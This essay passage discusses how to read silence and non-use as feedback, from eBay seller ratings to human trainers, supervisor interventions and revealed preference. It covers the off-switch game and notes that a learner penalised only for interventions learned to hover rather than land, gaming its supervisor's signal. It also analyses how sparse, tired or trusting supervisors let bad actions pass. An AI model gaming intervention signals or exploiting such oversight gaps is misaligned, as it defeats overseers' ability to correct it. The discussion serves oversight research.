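From 14 December 2011 to 2 January 2012, eBay changed the search rankings for a random 10% of its US traffic to place items from sellers with a higher EPP nearer the top. Nosko and Tadelis compared about 1.26 million users who saw the new ranking with 11.5 million who saw the usual one. They excluded people with more than one browser on record because they might have seen both rankings.

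| | Usual ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Average EPP in purchases | 61.57% | 62.27% |
| Users who bought again within 180 days | 61.55% | 61.85% |

The new ranking raised the share of users who came back by 0.3 percentage points, or 0.1 points after adjusting for small differences in the two groups' past purchases and activity. The effect was small, but the ranking had raised the average seller EPP across purchases by only 0.7 points. Among people who bought something during the experiment, Nosko and Tadelis estimate that a ten-point increase in the seller's EPP raised the chance of another purchase by about 2.5 points, with a margin of error of about two points.

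They had worried that the new ranking would reduce sales by pushing more relevant items down the page. But in the experiment, visits that included a search were just as likely to end in a purchase as under the usual ranking. Sellers whose items moved down may well have lost business, though.

The new ranking's effect on whether buyers returned was clearest among inexperienced buyers. In the quarter of users with the fewest past purchases, it raised the share who returned by about 0.25 percentage points. In the most experienced quarter, the increase was 0.03 percentage points, indistinguishable from zero. Nosko and Tadelis expected this, because newcomers have little other experience of the site and may judge all of it by one bad seller.

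The experiment is good evidence that EPP contains useful information about sellers that percent positive misses. It doesn't show what any particular silent buyer thought, and some of the effect may have come from showing people different products. *Canary in the e-Commerce Coal Mine* (Masterov, Mayer and Tadelis) used buyers' private messages instead of their silence and reached a similar conclusion. It found that the share of negative messages a seller received predicted whether that seller's buyers would stop using eBay.

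### Why the silence was bad news

Buyers on eBay risked more by complaining than by praising, because feedback was public and sellers could see who had left it. Before 2008, sellers could respond with negative feedback of their own. Nosko and Tadelis also mention one buyer whom a seller threatened by phone and another whom a seller sued. Buyers were more willing to criticise anonymously. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2023) reports that buyers gave a low mark in eBay's anonymous detailed ratings on 2.2% of sales by new sellers, but left public neutral or negative feedback on only 1.6%.

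In 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative feedback. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) say the change made it easier for buyers to share bad experiences. It also made Dellarocas and Wood's method unusable on later eBay data, as Nosko and Tadelis point out. Sellers could now only praise or stay silent, which gives two equations of the kind in the coin example. That is too few to solve for buyers' three unknown reporting rates, one for each level of satisfaction. An analyst couldn't simply reuse the 2002 rates, because the new rule had changed buyers' reasons for staying silent. EPP still worked because it needs only buyers' feedback and a count of sales.

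Some silence also has little to do with disappointment. Hui and colleagues found that buyers became less likely to leave feedback as a seller's record grew, by about 0.4 percentage points for every ten sales. They argue that people are more likely to leave feedback when a purchase has taught them something about the seller. Another smooth sale teaches buyers little about a seller with a long, good record, so more of them will leave no feedback, and the seller's EPP will fall slightly unless the analyst adjusts for the number of past sales.

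eBay now interprets some silence in the opposite way. In August 2025 eBay announced that it would leave positive feedback automatically for US sellers if the buyer hadn't left any, tracking showed that the item had arrived on time, and nobody had reported a problem. The company said that only about one in three buyers was leaving feedback. eBay's *Updates to Feedback* describes the same policy in the UK, where the automatic feedback appears seven days after delivery and counts towards the seller's score. A buyer who later leaves feedback replaces it.

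If all of A's and B's silent sales met these conditions, A would have 119 positives out of 120, or 99.2%, and B would have 149 out of 150, or 99.3%. B, whose EPP was 16.5 points lower than A's, would move slightly ahead.

Delivery records rule out some bad experiences. In the coin auctions, 40% of buyers' negative comments were about items that never arrived, but another 35% were about item quality, which tracking can't detect. According to eBay's *Trust and protections*, the company doesn't notify buyers when it adds automatic feedback, so a disappointed buyer may never think to correct it. Analysts should separate automatic entries from real buyers' feedback, which they can do in the UK data because the automatic ones carry a standard message.

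### When complaining is easier than praising

The comparison between A and B depends on what share of unhappy buyers complain. If only one in 20 does, a seller with a single negative comment may have had many bad sales, and B's additional silent buyers are a reason for concern. If nearly all of them do, each seller probably had only one or two unhappy buyers. In that case, B's 50 silent buyers were mostly content, and EPP penalises B for having customers who leave feedback less often.

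EPP can even rank a worse service above a better one. Suppose a company has two IT help desks. Users can click "not solved" if they still have a problem, but they must fill in a form to thank the staff. Desk X fixes most problems within a minute, so its users rarely bother with the form. Users of desk Y spend half an hour with a technician and are more likely to fill it in.

| | Desk X | Desk Y |
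|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Satisfied users | 950 | 800 |
| Satisfied users who send thanks | 38 (4%) | 80 (10%) |
| Dissatisfied users who click "not solved" | 40 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| EPP | 3.8% | 8% |

Desk Y has more than twice the EPP of desk X despite having four times as many dissatisfied users. Dividing complaints by all users would rank the desks correctly, at 4% for X and 16% for Y, because dissatisfied users are equally likely to complain about either desk.

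Changing the feedback form can change how much effort it takes to leave feedback. Amazon's *Update to seller feedback experience* (2025) announced star-only ratings, so satisfied customers don't have to think of something to write.

### What to know before applying this to AI answers

A developer could calculate an EPP for a chatbot by dividing its thumbs-up by all its answers. To tell whether a low figure is bad news, the developer needs to know how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings. The eBay rates don't apply, because chatbot users don't risk a lawsuit by complaining or get praise in return for giving it. Dissatisfied chatbot users may well be more likely to respond than satisfied ones, as Morandi and Viswanathan assume. But if a thumbs-down opens a form and a thumbs-up doesn't, complaining may again be more trouble than praising. A random follow-up can measure both rates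 for the buttons in use.

Satisfied users also need to give a thumbs-up at similar rates for whatever the developer is comparing. People may rate a poem they enjoyed more often than a correct postcode, so a lower EPP for factual questions wouldn't show that the factual answers were worse. Comparing two versions of a model is safer if the developer assigns users to them at random and keeps the buttons the same. Even then, a version that asks for a thumbs-up after every answer could get a higher EPP without being more helpful. Nosko and Tadelis anticipated a similar problem on eBay and advised against publishing EPP, because sellers would probably harass silent buyers for feedback.

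Dellarocas and Wood's method requires a second person with a related experience, and most private conversations with a chatbot involve only one person. Customer service sometimes involves two, since a human agent who takes over from a chatbot could rate how well it handled the case, and the customer could rate the same conversation. The developer would need to hide the agent's and customer's ratings from each other and check that low ratings from agents tend to coincide with low ratings from customers.

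## Interpreting a trainer or supervisor who does not react

People who train or supervise a machine have a duty to react to what it does, so an analyst has better grounds for interpreting their silence than the silence of chatbot users or eBay buyers, who have no such duty. The right interpretation depends on how often trainers and supervisors react to good actions and how often they react to bad ones.

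### Bayes' rule for silence

Suppose a trainer praises 70% of a robot's correct actions and punishes 20% of its wrong ones. The trainer is then silent after 30% of correct actions and 80% of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | silence) = P(silence | correct) × P(correct) / P(silence).

If a trainer praises 70% of correct actions and punishes 20% of wrong ones, and actions are equally likely to be correct or wrong beforehand, then an action that gets no response has a 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.40), or 27%, chance of being correct. If the trainer instead praises 20% of correct actions and punishes 70% of wrong ones, the chance is 73%.

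The same rule is simpler in odds. Silence multiplies the odds that an action was correct by

P(silence | correct) / P(silence | wrong),

which is 0.3 / 0.8, or 0.375, for the trainer who mostly praises. When the two rates are equal, the odds don't change. This is true of a trainer who reacts to nearly everything and also of one who has left the room.

The meaning of silence also depends on how often the robot is right to begin with. If it already gets 90% of its actions right, silence from the trainer who mostly praises lowers the chance that an action was correct, but only to 77%.

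Repeated silence is stronger evidence. If the robot tries the same action three times and this trainer never reacts, the chance that the action is correct falls from 50% to 5%. That calculation assumes the trainer decided separately each time whether to react, which would be wrong if, for example, the trainer was on the phone during all three attempts.

### Learning a trainer's habits

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) built this reasoning into a learning algorithm. People taught an animated dog to chase rats. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 places around the edge of the screen, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could reward it, punish it or do nothing.

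The researchers sorted training sessions by whether people reacted to more than half of the dog's correct moves and more than half of its wrong ones.

| Strategy | Volunteers' sessions | Paid online workers' sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (reacts to most moves of both kinds) | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Reward-focused (reacts mainly to correct moves) | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Punishment-focused (reacts mainly to wrong moves) | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
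| Inactive (seldom reacts) | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

Many of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, and dog trainers often give treats for good behaviour and ignore mistakes. The online workers earned a bonus if their dog learned well, which may have encouraged them to react to everything. Habits evidently differ a lot between groups, so an algorithm can't assume that silence always means the same thing.

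Loftin and colleagues' algorithm estimates each trainer's habits during training. It starts with situations where rewards and punishments have already made the right move clear. If a trainer has repeatedly rewarded the dog for running left towards one particular rat, the algorithm can count how often that trainer was silent when the dog ran left there and how often when it ran elsewhere. It uses those rates to interpret silence in less certain situations, then re-estimates the rates. For each rat position it picks the move with the highest value of

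w × (rewards − punishments) + s × silences.

The weight w depends on how often trainers react wrongly by mistake, which the volunteers did about 8.5% of the time. The weight s is the logarithm of the ratio of the silence rate after correct moves to the rate after wrong moves, averaged over the strategies that could explain the session so far. It is negative for a reward-focused trainer, positive for a punishment-focused one and zero if the two rates are equal. For the trainer who praises 70% of correct moves and punishes 20% of wrong ones, with the volunteers' error rate, w is about 2.4 and s is about −0.8, so three silences cancel out one reward.

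The first of two tests with volunteers used a simpler version of the algorithm that ignored silence, so interpreting silence can't explain its advantage over two methods that treated feedback as points to maximise. It learned the right move for all 12 positions in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for those methods.

In the second test, the version that inferred trainers' habits learned all 12 moves in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for the version that ignored silence, and it needed fewer attempts. Only 26 people finished training a dog in this test, and about three quarters of the sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, which makes silence informative. The gain would probably be smaller with trainers like the online workers.

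Loftin and colleagues also simulated trainers who guided a learner around a grid. The table gives the average number of steps the learner took to work out what the trainer wanted.

| How the learner treats silence | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the trainer's strategy | 69 | 76 |
| Knows the strategy from the start | 65 | 51 |
| Ignores silence | 153 | 191 |
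| Assumes the opposite strategy | Usually failed | Usually failed |

These trainers behaved exactly as the algorithm's model assumes, which makes the algorithm look better than it otherwise would. Even with these trainers, a learner that ignored silence took two to three times as long to learn the task, and one that got the meaning of silence backwards counted each ignored mistake as a success and usually never learned it.

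Real trainers also change their habits. One volunteer rewarded every correct move at first, then only some of them once the dog had improved, and ignored mistakes throughout. Early in the session, this trainer's silence meant a mistake, but later it could also follow a correct move. In about 15% of sessions in the first test, the trainer changed strategy between the first half and the second, which the algorithm cannot represent.

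### Telling people what silence will mean

A designer could try to avoid the problem by telling people how the machine will interpret silence. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues tried this in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* with 26 volunteers, who watched recordings of the video game Pac-Man and pressed one key for correct moves and another for bad ones. The character paused after each move so that they could respond, but they were still silent about 30% of the time.

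In the first round, the volunteers received no instructions about silence. The researchers then told half of them that the program would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. Everyone judged the same moves again, in mirror image so that the recordings looked new. A learning program then played 1,000 games on each of two boards, using these judgments as well as its own results.

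| Source of the judgments | Average score, first board | Average score, second board |
|---|---|---|
| None | 426 | 354 |
| A program that knew one way to win | 444 | 372 |
| Volunteers with no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| Volunteers told that silence would mean "no mistake" | 447 | 371 |
| Volunteers told that silence would mean "could do better" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence would count as approval made their judgments less useful, and telling them the opposite made little difference. The uninstructed round always came first, so boredom may have lowered the later scores, but it wouldn't explain why one group's judgments worsened so much more than the other's.

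Cederborg and colleagues also varied how the program interpreted silence. It did better when it counted silence as approval, even with judgments from volunteers who had expected it to count silence as disapproval. The recordings showed the researchers' own play, which was much better than random, so a move that met with silence was probably good whatever the volunteer meant by it, just as most of the 90%-accurate robot's actions were. Labelling every move as good, regardless of what the volunteers thought, also worked better than labelling every move as bad. The result therefore doesn't show that people are usually silent because they are content.

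### Doing nothing as a choice

A person standing next to a robot's off switch can press it or do nothing. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat doing nothing as a choice that reveals what the person wants. Pressing the switch leaves the robot motionless, and doing nothing lets it carry on with its plan. If carrying on is worth d more to the person than stopping, the chance that the person does nothing is

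1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where β measures how reliably people pick the better option. With β equal to 1, a person leaves the robot on 88% of the time when carrying on is better by 2, and 12% of the time when it is worse by 2. With β equal to 0, both figures are 50% and the choice reveals nothing. The robot can put these probabilities into Bayes' rule to update its estimate of what the person values.

Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and spoken instructions, by asking what else the person could have done. They warn that the analyst may get the list of alternatives wrong, for example by including the robot's off switch when a visitor doesn't know it exists.

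In the off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, described in 2016, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait to see whether its owner switches it off. Suppose the owner always picks the better option, and the robot is considering an action that has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. The owner knows which it is, but the robot doesn't. On average, acting immediately is worth 2 and switching itself off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6, because the owner will allow the action if it is good and prevent it if it is bad. If the owner leaves the robot on, the robot can be certain that the action is worth taking.

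This gives the robot a reason to let people switch it off, but it depends on the owner paying attention. If the owner is asleep half the time, waiting is worth only 4, and a robot that is still on afterwards should raise its estimate that the action is good from 60% to 75%, not to 100%. If the owner is always asleep, waiting is no better than acting immediately.

### Learning from interventions

People who supervise robots often take over the controls for a few seconds and then hand them back. A robot can learn from what they do while in control, but some methods also treat the time when they don't step in as evidence that the robot's behaviour was tolerable. These methods need some model of why people step in.

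*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) gives a robot a reward of −1 for the step just before an intervention and 0 for any step where the supervisor leaves it alone. The robot learns by trial and error to collect as few penalties as possible. The simulated supervisors usually stepped in when their own action would have been better than the robot's by more than a set margin. They didn't need to be skilled, because it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well.

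The timing of the interventions mattered. On a simulated task of turning a pen in a robotic hand, where 100 is an expert's score, RLIF averaged 78 with these supervisors and 35 with supervisors who stepped in at random. With a person supervising, a real robot learned in about 20 minutes to fit a peg into a tight hole every time, and it learned to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

A robot can avoid interventions without doing its job. Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, simulated a spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it only when it descended too fast near the ground. RLIF learned to stay away from the ground, so the craft never landed and the supervisor had no reason to intervene.

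Pronovost and colleagues measure how informative a supervisor is by comparing all the policies that keep interventions to a minimum. If the best and worst of these perform the task about equally well, the robot can learn the task just by avoiding interventions. If they differ widely, as hovering and landing do, the robot needs another source of information. Their method, RIFT, uses an earlier policy that contains some information about the task, such as one trained to imitate demonstrations. It penalises the robot for interventions and for departing from that policy, and the spacecraft learned to land when trained this way.

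RIFT depends on the earlier policy being informative. When the researchers instead started from a policy they had trained only to avoid interventions, that policy succeeded about half the time and RIFT hardly improved it. The policy could learn to avoid crashing from the supervisor's silence, but it couldn't learn to land.

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, use a more detailed model of the supervisor. They point out that a person is more likely to grab the controls when a robot arm moves towards a glass jar than when the jar is plastic. People also decide before they see what the robot will do, so they have to rely on their expectations. In this model,

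P(step in) = Φ(value of own action − value expected from the robot − effort of stepping in),

where Φ uses a bell curve to turn a number into a probability. For example, Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%.

Suppose the robot is equally likely to do as well as the supervisor would or to make a mistake that loses 2 units of value, and the supervisor can tell in advance which will happen. If stepping in takes effort equivalent to 1 unit, supervisors step in for 84% of mistakes and 16% of good actions. An action that they let proceed is then 84% likely to be good. If stepping in takes effort equivalent to 3 units, they don't step in for most mistakes, and an action that they let proceed is only 54% likely to be good.

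MILE learns the supervisor's expectations and the robot's policy together, using the moments when the supervisor doesn't intervene as well as the interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık tested it on a real robot that had to put an eight-sided block through a matching hole. It reached 80% success after four rounds of three attempts, while the competing methods improved little. In a study with ten people, it also predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network did. However, the model uses only the current moment, so it can't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

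Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people tend to wait before intervening. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The robot's individual actions were about as good when people intervened as when they didn't, but it had usually stopped making progress before an intervention.

The researchers turned this into a rule that predicts an intervention whenever recent progress falls below a threshold. On held-out data, the rule caught 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on bad actions. But people stepped in at only 17.5% of the moments it flagged. Since they stepped in at about 8% of all moments, these figures imply they were silent at roughly 83% of stalled moments and 95% of the others. A single moment of silence therefore lowers the chance that the robot has stalled only from 29% to 26%, though a long stretch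 of silence would be stronger evidence.

Their learning method, also called Q-OIL, doesn't treat silence as approval. It gives the robot a bonus for the actions people take during interventions, and otherwise rewards it only for completing the task. The bonus encourages the robot to explore what people tried without copying it exactly. This is sensible because the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52% to 70% of corrections. A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle in the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of tests, while the best competing method never succeeded.

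RLIF, which penalises the last step before an intervention, failed to learn in the time available when four people supervised simulated robots. That penalty makes little sense if people are reacting to a longer stall, but another method without it also failed.

### When the supervisor isn't looking

Suppose an AI agent books travel for a company, and 20% of its bookings are bad. A supervisor looks at one booking in ten, catches 90% of the bad ones among those, and never objects to a good one. Out of 1,000 bookings, we would expect:

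| | Bookings | Bad bookings | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor looked and objected | 18 | 18 | 100% |
| Supervisor looked and said nothing | 82 | 2 | 2.4% |
| Supervisor never looked | 900 | 180 | 20% |
| All bookings without an objection | 982 | 182 | 18.5% |

If the supervisor does not react to a booking, the chance that it is bad falls only from 20% to 18.5%. Catching every bad booking among those the supervisor looks at would lower it only to 18.4%, while looking at twice as many would lower it to 17%. The company would learn more from recording which bookings the supervisor opened, because it could then separate the 82 that the supervisor accepted from the 900 that nobody checked.

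Silence becomes more informative if the agent does the same thing repeatedly. Suppose it always books the same hotel, and there is a 20% chance that this is a mistake. After 20 bookings without an objection, the chance falls to 3.7% if the supervisor chooses at random which bookings to check. If the supervisor never checks hotels, the chance stays at 20%.

The same distinction matters when a machine learns from interventions. In one of Pronovost and colleagues' simulations, the supervisor randomly missed 90% of needed interventions, and RIFT still succeeded 99% of the time. Random misses shrink the average penalty for a bad action from 1 to 0.1, but they don't change which actions are worst. RLIF's success rate fell from 66% to 45%, although its results varied widely between runs. If a supervisor always overlooks one kind of mistake, the penalty for it disappears and neither method can learn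 from interventions to avoid it.

A delayed objection causes a different error. If a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor takes a second to react, RLIF penalises an action that came well after the mistake and records the mistake itself as tolerated. In simulations by Pronovost and colleagues, a delay of 32 steps reduced RLIF's success rate from 62% to 1%, while RIFT stayed at 99%. People who give rewards can have the same trouble. One trainer in a study by Loftin and colleagues complained of getting the timing wrong and confusing the dog.

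Fatigue makes silence less informative as a shift goes on. Suppose 20% of bookings are bad, and a supervisor who looks at every booking catches 90% of the bad ones in the first hour and 30% in the last. A booking that passes without objection then has a 2.4% chance of being bad in the first hour and a 15% chance in the last. The log would show fewer objections over time, which could easily be mistaken for progress. Luo and colleagues saw interventions fall as their simulated robot improved, but a tired supervisor would produce a similar decline without any improvement. Showing the supervisor some of the morning's cases again in the afternoon would help distinguish fatigue from improvement.

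Trust can have the same effect on an attentive supervisor. In MILE's model, people compare their own action with the one they expect from the robot. Suppose the robot is about to make a mistake with a penalty of 3, and stepping in takes an effort of 1. Under the model, a supervisor who expects the mistake steps in 98% of the time, but one who trusts the robot to do as well as a person steps in only 16% of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people's expectations are accurate and leave mistaken ones to future research. Since trust tends to grow with a good record, a supervisor may be especially slow to notice a new kind of mistake after months without trouble.

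A company can measure the combined effect of these problems by adding known mistakes to the supervisor's queue and making sure the agent never carries them out. If the supervisor catches 27 out of 300, the chance of silence after a bad action is 91%, which is the figure to use in Bayes' rule. The planted mistakes have to resemble real ones, and the company should spread them across the whole shift and every type of task, since an average can hide a type of mistake the supervisor never catches.

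## When choosing not to use something reveals a preference

Suppose a company gives its staff an AI tool that summarises meetings, and its records show exactly who noticed the tool and who used it. To conclude that the people who didn't use the tool would rather do without it, the company still has to assume that their behaviour matches their preferences. Economists and philosophers have argued since the 1930s about when that assumption is safe.

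### What a choice can reveal

The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that we could learn what people prefer from what they choose, without asking how they feel. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) gives the standard criterion that a person prefers x to y if and only if they choose x when y is also available. By this criterion, an employee who writes her own minutes when she could use the summariser prefers writing them herself.

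The conclusion covers only the options she had. She might choose the summariser over having no minutes at all, or choose a version that could tell her colleagues' voices apart. It also depends on four conditions:

- **The option was available.** Her licence hadn't expired, and the tool worked in the meetings she attends.
- **She knew about it.** She had noticed the button and had it in mind when she started typing.
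- **She understood it.** She didn't wrongly believe, for example, that it sent recordings to her manager.
- **She was free to choose either way.** If her manager thinks that using the tool is lazy, not using it may reveal only a wish to please the manager.

### The case for looking only at choices

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer made a well-known defence of this approach in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. They argued that economics is about explaining and predicting choices, and that a preference is a way of describing consistent ones. On this view, if the employee writes her own minutes week after week, saying that she prefers to do so summarises what she does, and evidence about her feelings can't prove it wrong. This is enough for some purposes. A finance department deciding how many licences to renew needs a forecast of use, and past use may provide a good one.

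The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. If the employee avoids the summariser because she thinks it reports to her manager, she may start using it once she learns that it doesn't. A forecast based on her past choices would then be wrong, even though her preferences hadn't changed.

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen pointed out that people also act on manners and commitments. A polite guest may take an apple from a full bowl but leave the last one, even though he wants an apple just as much. Similarly, an employee might think the summariser is excellent but refuse to use it because a colleague is paid to take minutes. We could say that, all things considered, she prefers not to use it, but improving the summaries would not address her reason for refusing.

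The strongest reply is probably the philosopher Johanna Thoma's. She accepts that analysts must refer to people's beliefs to describe the options, but argues that preferences can still be patterns of choice among the options so described. On this view, the worried employee has turned down "a summariser that reports to my manager", and her choice does reveal a preference against that. This answers much of Hausman's objection, but it doesn't help an analyst who has only a usage log, because the log doesn't record how the person who declined the option saw it.

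### Options people don't have in mind

A person's consideration set, the options they have in mind when they choose, is often much smaller than the set of available options. Suppose 20% of employees use the summariser. Perhaps every employee knew about it and a fifth liked it, or perhaps only a fifth knew about it and all of those liked it. The usage figures would be the same in both cases, just as an album can get few clicks either because people dislike it or because few people saw it.

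The company could find out by making the summariser more prominent for a random group, say with a full-screen notice. If use in that group stays at 20%, lack of awareness wasn't the problem. If it rises to 40%, 40% of employees like the tool enough to use it, and half of them hadn't known about it. This assumes that everyone reads the notice and that it doesn't change anyone's opinion of the tool.

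Masatlioglu and colleagues worked out what we can learn without such an experiment by observing one person's choices as the available options change. They assume that if someone hasn't noticed an option, removing it doesn't change which other options they notice. They call a consideration set that behaves this way an attention filter. For example, someone who looks only at the first page of search results sees the same results after something is deleted from page two.

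Suppose a person chooses x but switches to something else when another option, y, is removed. If they hadn't noticed y, removing it would have made no difference, so they must have noticed y and preferred x to it. Preferences found this way can be chained, so someone who prefers x to z and z to y also prefers x to y. Masatlioglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, choices reveal these preferences and no others.

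In one of their examples, a shopper looks only in a supermarket's first aisle, which holds at most two cereals. Bran and muesli come in big boxes that can't share an aisle, and the store puts muesli and oats in the first aisle whenever it has them.

| Cereals in the store | Cereals in the first aisle | Shopper's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Granola, bran, oats, muesli | Oats, muesli | Oats |
| Granola, bran, oats | Bran, oats | Bran |
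| Granola, bran | Granola, bran | Granola |
| Bran, muesli | Muesli | Muesli |

The shopper prefers bran to muesli, even though they never buy bran when the store has muesli and the last row suggests the opposite preference. Removing the muesli from the full range changed the choice from oats to bran, so the shopper prefers oats to muesli. Removing the oats as well changed the choice from bran to granola, so the shopper prefers bran to oats, and therefore to muesli. An analyst can work this out without knowing anything about the aisles.

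The method depends on people changing their choices in this particular way. If someone's choices are perfectly consistent, they may have noticed only the option they chose each time, so we learn nothing about their preferences. An employee who never uses the summariser, whatever else is on offer, is consistent in this way, so the method can't tell us whether they dislike it or haven't noticed it.

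In *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, Freer and Nosratabadi (2023) used data from an experiment in which people chose from various subsets of ten options, and could recover no preferences for 63% of the participants. When they added the assumption that people consider at least two options before choosing, they could recover at least five of the 45 possible pairwise preferences for everyone, and nine on average, about a third of what they would have recovered by assuming full attention. Of the participants whose choices fitted the original model, fewer than 1% no longer fitted once this assumption was added.

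The added assumption seems reasonable for people in an experiment who have a list in front of them, but riskier for someone at work who opens a blank document out of habit and never thinks about the summariser.

### Using prices to separate attention from taste

Changes in price can also reveal whether people are paying attention. If someone whose insurance renews automatically each year compares all the plans, a $100 increase in the price of their own plan should affect their choice as much as a $100 cut in the price of every other plan. If they don't look at other plans, they won't notice the cut, but the increase may prompt them to shop around. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses this difference to estimate how many people are paying attention.

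Suppose 20% of a default plan's customers compare it with a rival plan each year, and half of those people choose the rival, so the rival gets 10% of customers. If the rival cuts its price by $10, the share of comparers who choose it rises to 52%, and it gets 0.20 × 0.52, or 10.4%. If the default plan instead raises its price by $10, comparers again choose the rival 52% of the time, but the rival gets 11.44%. Since 11.44 is 10% more than 10.4, the price increase must have raised the share of customers who compare by 10%, from 20% to 22%.

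An analyst who sees only the market shares can calculate the 10% increase but not the 20% starting point. Calculating the starting point requires another assumption, such as that everyone would compare plans if the default became expensive enough. The method also assumes that a dollar matters equally whichever plan it is spent on, and that hidden influences on attention are unrelated to hidden tastes. The last assumption would fail if enthusiasts were more likely both to notice a product and to enjoy it.

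Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their approach in an experiment with ten items from the Yale bookstore. Each of 149 Yale students made 50 choices, each time from a random subset of the ten items. The researchers knew which items had been on the screen but withheld this from the models. A standard model that assumed students had seen all ten items estimated the effect of price at less than a third of its true size, because expensive items had appeared more often. It also made one rarely shown item look much less appealing than the comparison item, although students who saw both tended to prefer the rarely shown one. Their own model, which allowed for limited attention, corrected both errors, though its estimates for rarely shown items were imprecise.

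They then studied about 79,000 cases of older Americans choosing prescription drug insurance through Medicare, the US government's health programme. Almost 94% kept the previous year's plan. If everyone had compared all the plans, this would imply that switching felt as bad as losing $1,224, roughly what people spent on premiums and drugs in a year. Allowing for inattention reduced the figure to $287. Using their model, they estimated that only 15% of people considered any plan but their own, so for most people, keeping a plan was little evidence of whether they liked it.

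Abaluck and Adams-Prassl simulated a policy of moving people to cheaper plans unless they objected. Moving everyone brought almost no benefit on average, because the savings were often too small to justify the trouble of adjusting to a new plan. Moving only those who would save at least $300 brought large benefits. Under either policy, few objections would be weak evidence of consent, just as few opt-outs are when a training setting is on by default.

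### When the only alternative is to go without

Comparing price changes doesn't work when people are deciding whether to buy a single product. Patel (2025), in *Price-Based Attention and Welfare*, notes that the method needs at least three alternatives if going without is an option. Patel studies a different model, in which everyone values the product equally but each person ignores it above a certain price.

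Suppose 60% of people subscribe to an AI tool at $10 a month, 30% at $20 and nobody at $40. The usual interpretation is that people value the tool differently, and that the 40% who don't subscribe at $10 value it at less than $10. In Patel's model, the tool is worth $40 a month to everyone, and the 40% never consider it because $10 is above the price at which they stop looking. They would each gain $30 a month by subscribing.

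The models also give different estimates of the harm from a price rise. If the price goes from $10 to $20, half the subscribers leave. On the usual interpretation, each person who leaves loses at most $10 of benefit, since they valued the tool at less than $20. In Patel's model, each loses $30.

Patel proves that whenever tastes differ in the usual way and income doesn't affect the choice, the attention model can produce exactly the same sales as differences in taste would. The model's assumption that everyone values the product equally is unrealistic, since people surely differ in both taste and attention. But the result means that even a complete record of sales at every price may not show whether nonbuyers are uninterested or just aren't looking. A company could ask a random group of nonbuyers to try the tool for a month and then see who pays to keep it.

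### When a machine assumes the wrong options

Machines that learn from people's choices can misread them by assuming that people noticed every option. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping caught their eye. A cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, but the shopper didn't notice it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy wrapping and high prices.

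We can quantify this with the formula that Jeon and colleagues used for a person beside an off switch. Suppose the robot initially thinks it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy packet 2 units more or 2 units less than the plain one. As with the off switch, a shopper who saw both packets would pick the one they valued more 88% of the time. The purchase therefore raises the robot's belief that the shopper prefers flashy packets from 50% to 88%. If the robot knew that the shopper had noticed only one packet, its belief would stay at 50%.

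Freedman and colleagues tested which errors do the most harm by simulating people demonstrating routes across a grid that contained lava. The robot had a list of routes that it treated as the person's options, and the researchers introduced several kinds of error into this list. They then measured how much worse the robot performed than it would have with the correct list.

| Did the person have the best route available? | Error in the robot's list | Average loss |
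|---|---|---|
| Yes | Left out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Yes | Included options the person didn't have | −0.04 |
| Yes | Both errors | −0.001 |
| No | Included options the person didn't have | 0.228 |
| No | Both errors | 2.059 |

When the person could choose the best route, the errors hardly mattered on average. The worst results came when the person lacked the best route and the robot's list both left out routes the person had and included routes they didn't. In one example, someone could choose only between two bad routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list left out the worse route and included several better ones. The person's choice was the worst route on that list, so the robot concluded that they preferred long routes through lava.

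The median loss was zero for every type of error, and a few disastrous cases account for most of the average loss of 2.059. Most of the lists were drawn at random, whereas real people overlook options for reasons. When the researchers simulated a person who considered only routes that ended at the goal, a single extra route on the robot's list caused a loss of 0.666.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving robots longer lists of options, because a list that contains everything the person could really choose avoids the worst case. With usage data, however, a list that includes everything in a catalogue brings back the mistake of counting unseen items as rejections.

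### Use that people would rather avoid

Even people who know their options may not do what they want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares online platforms to a bowl of crisps at a party, where a guest who empties the bowl may hope the host won't refill it.

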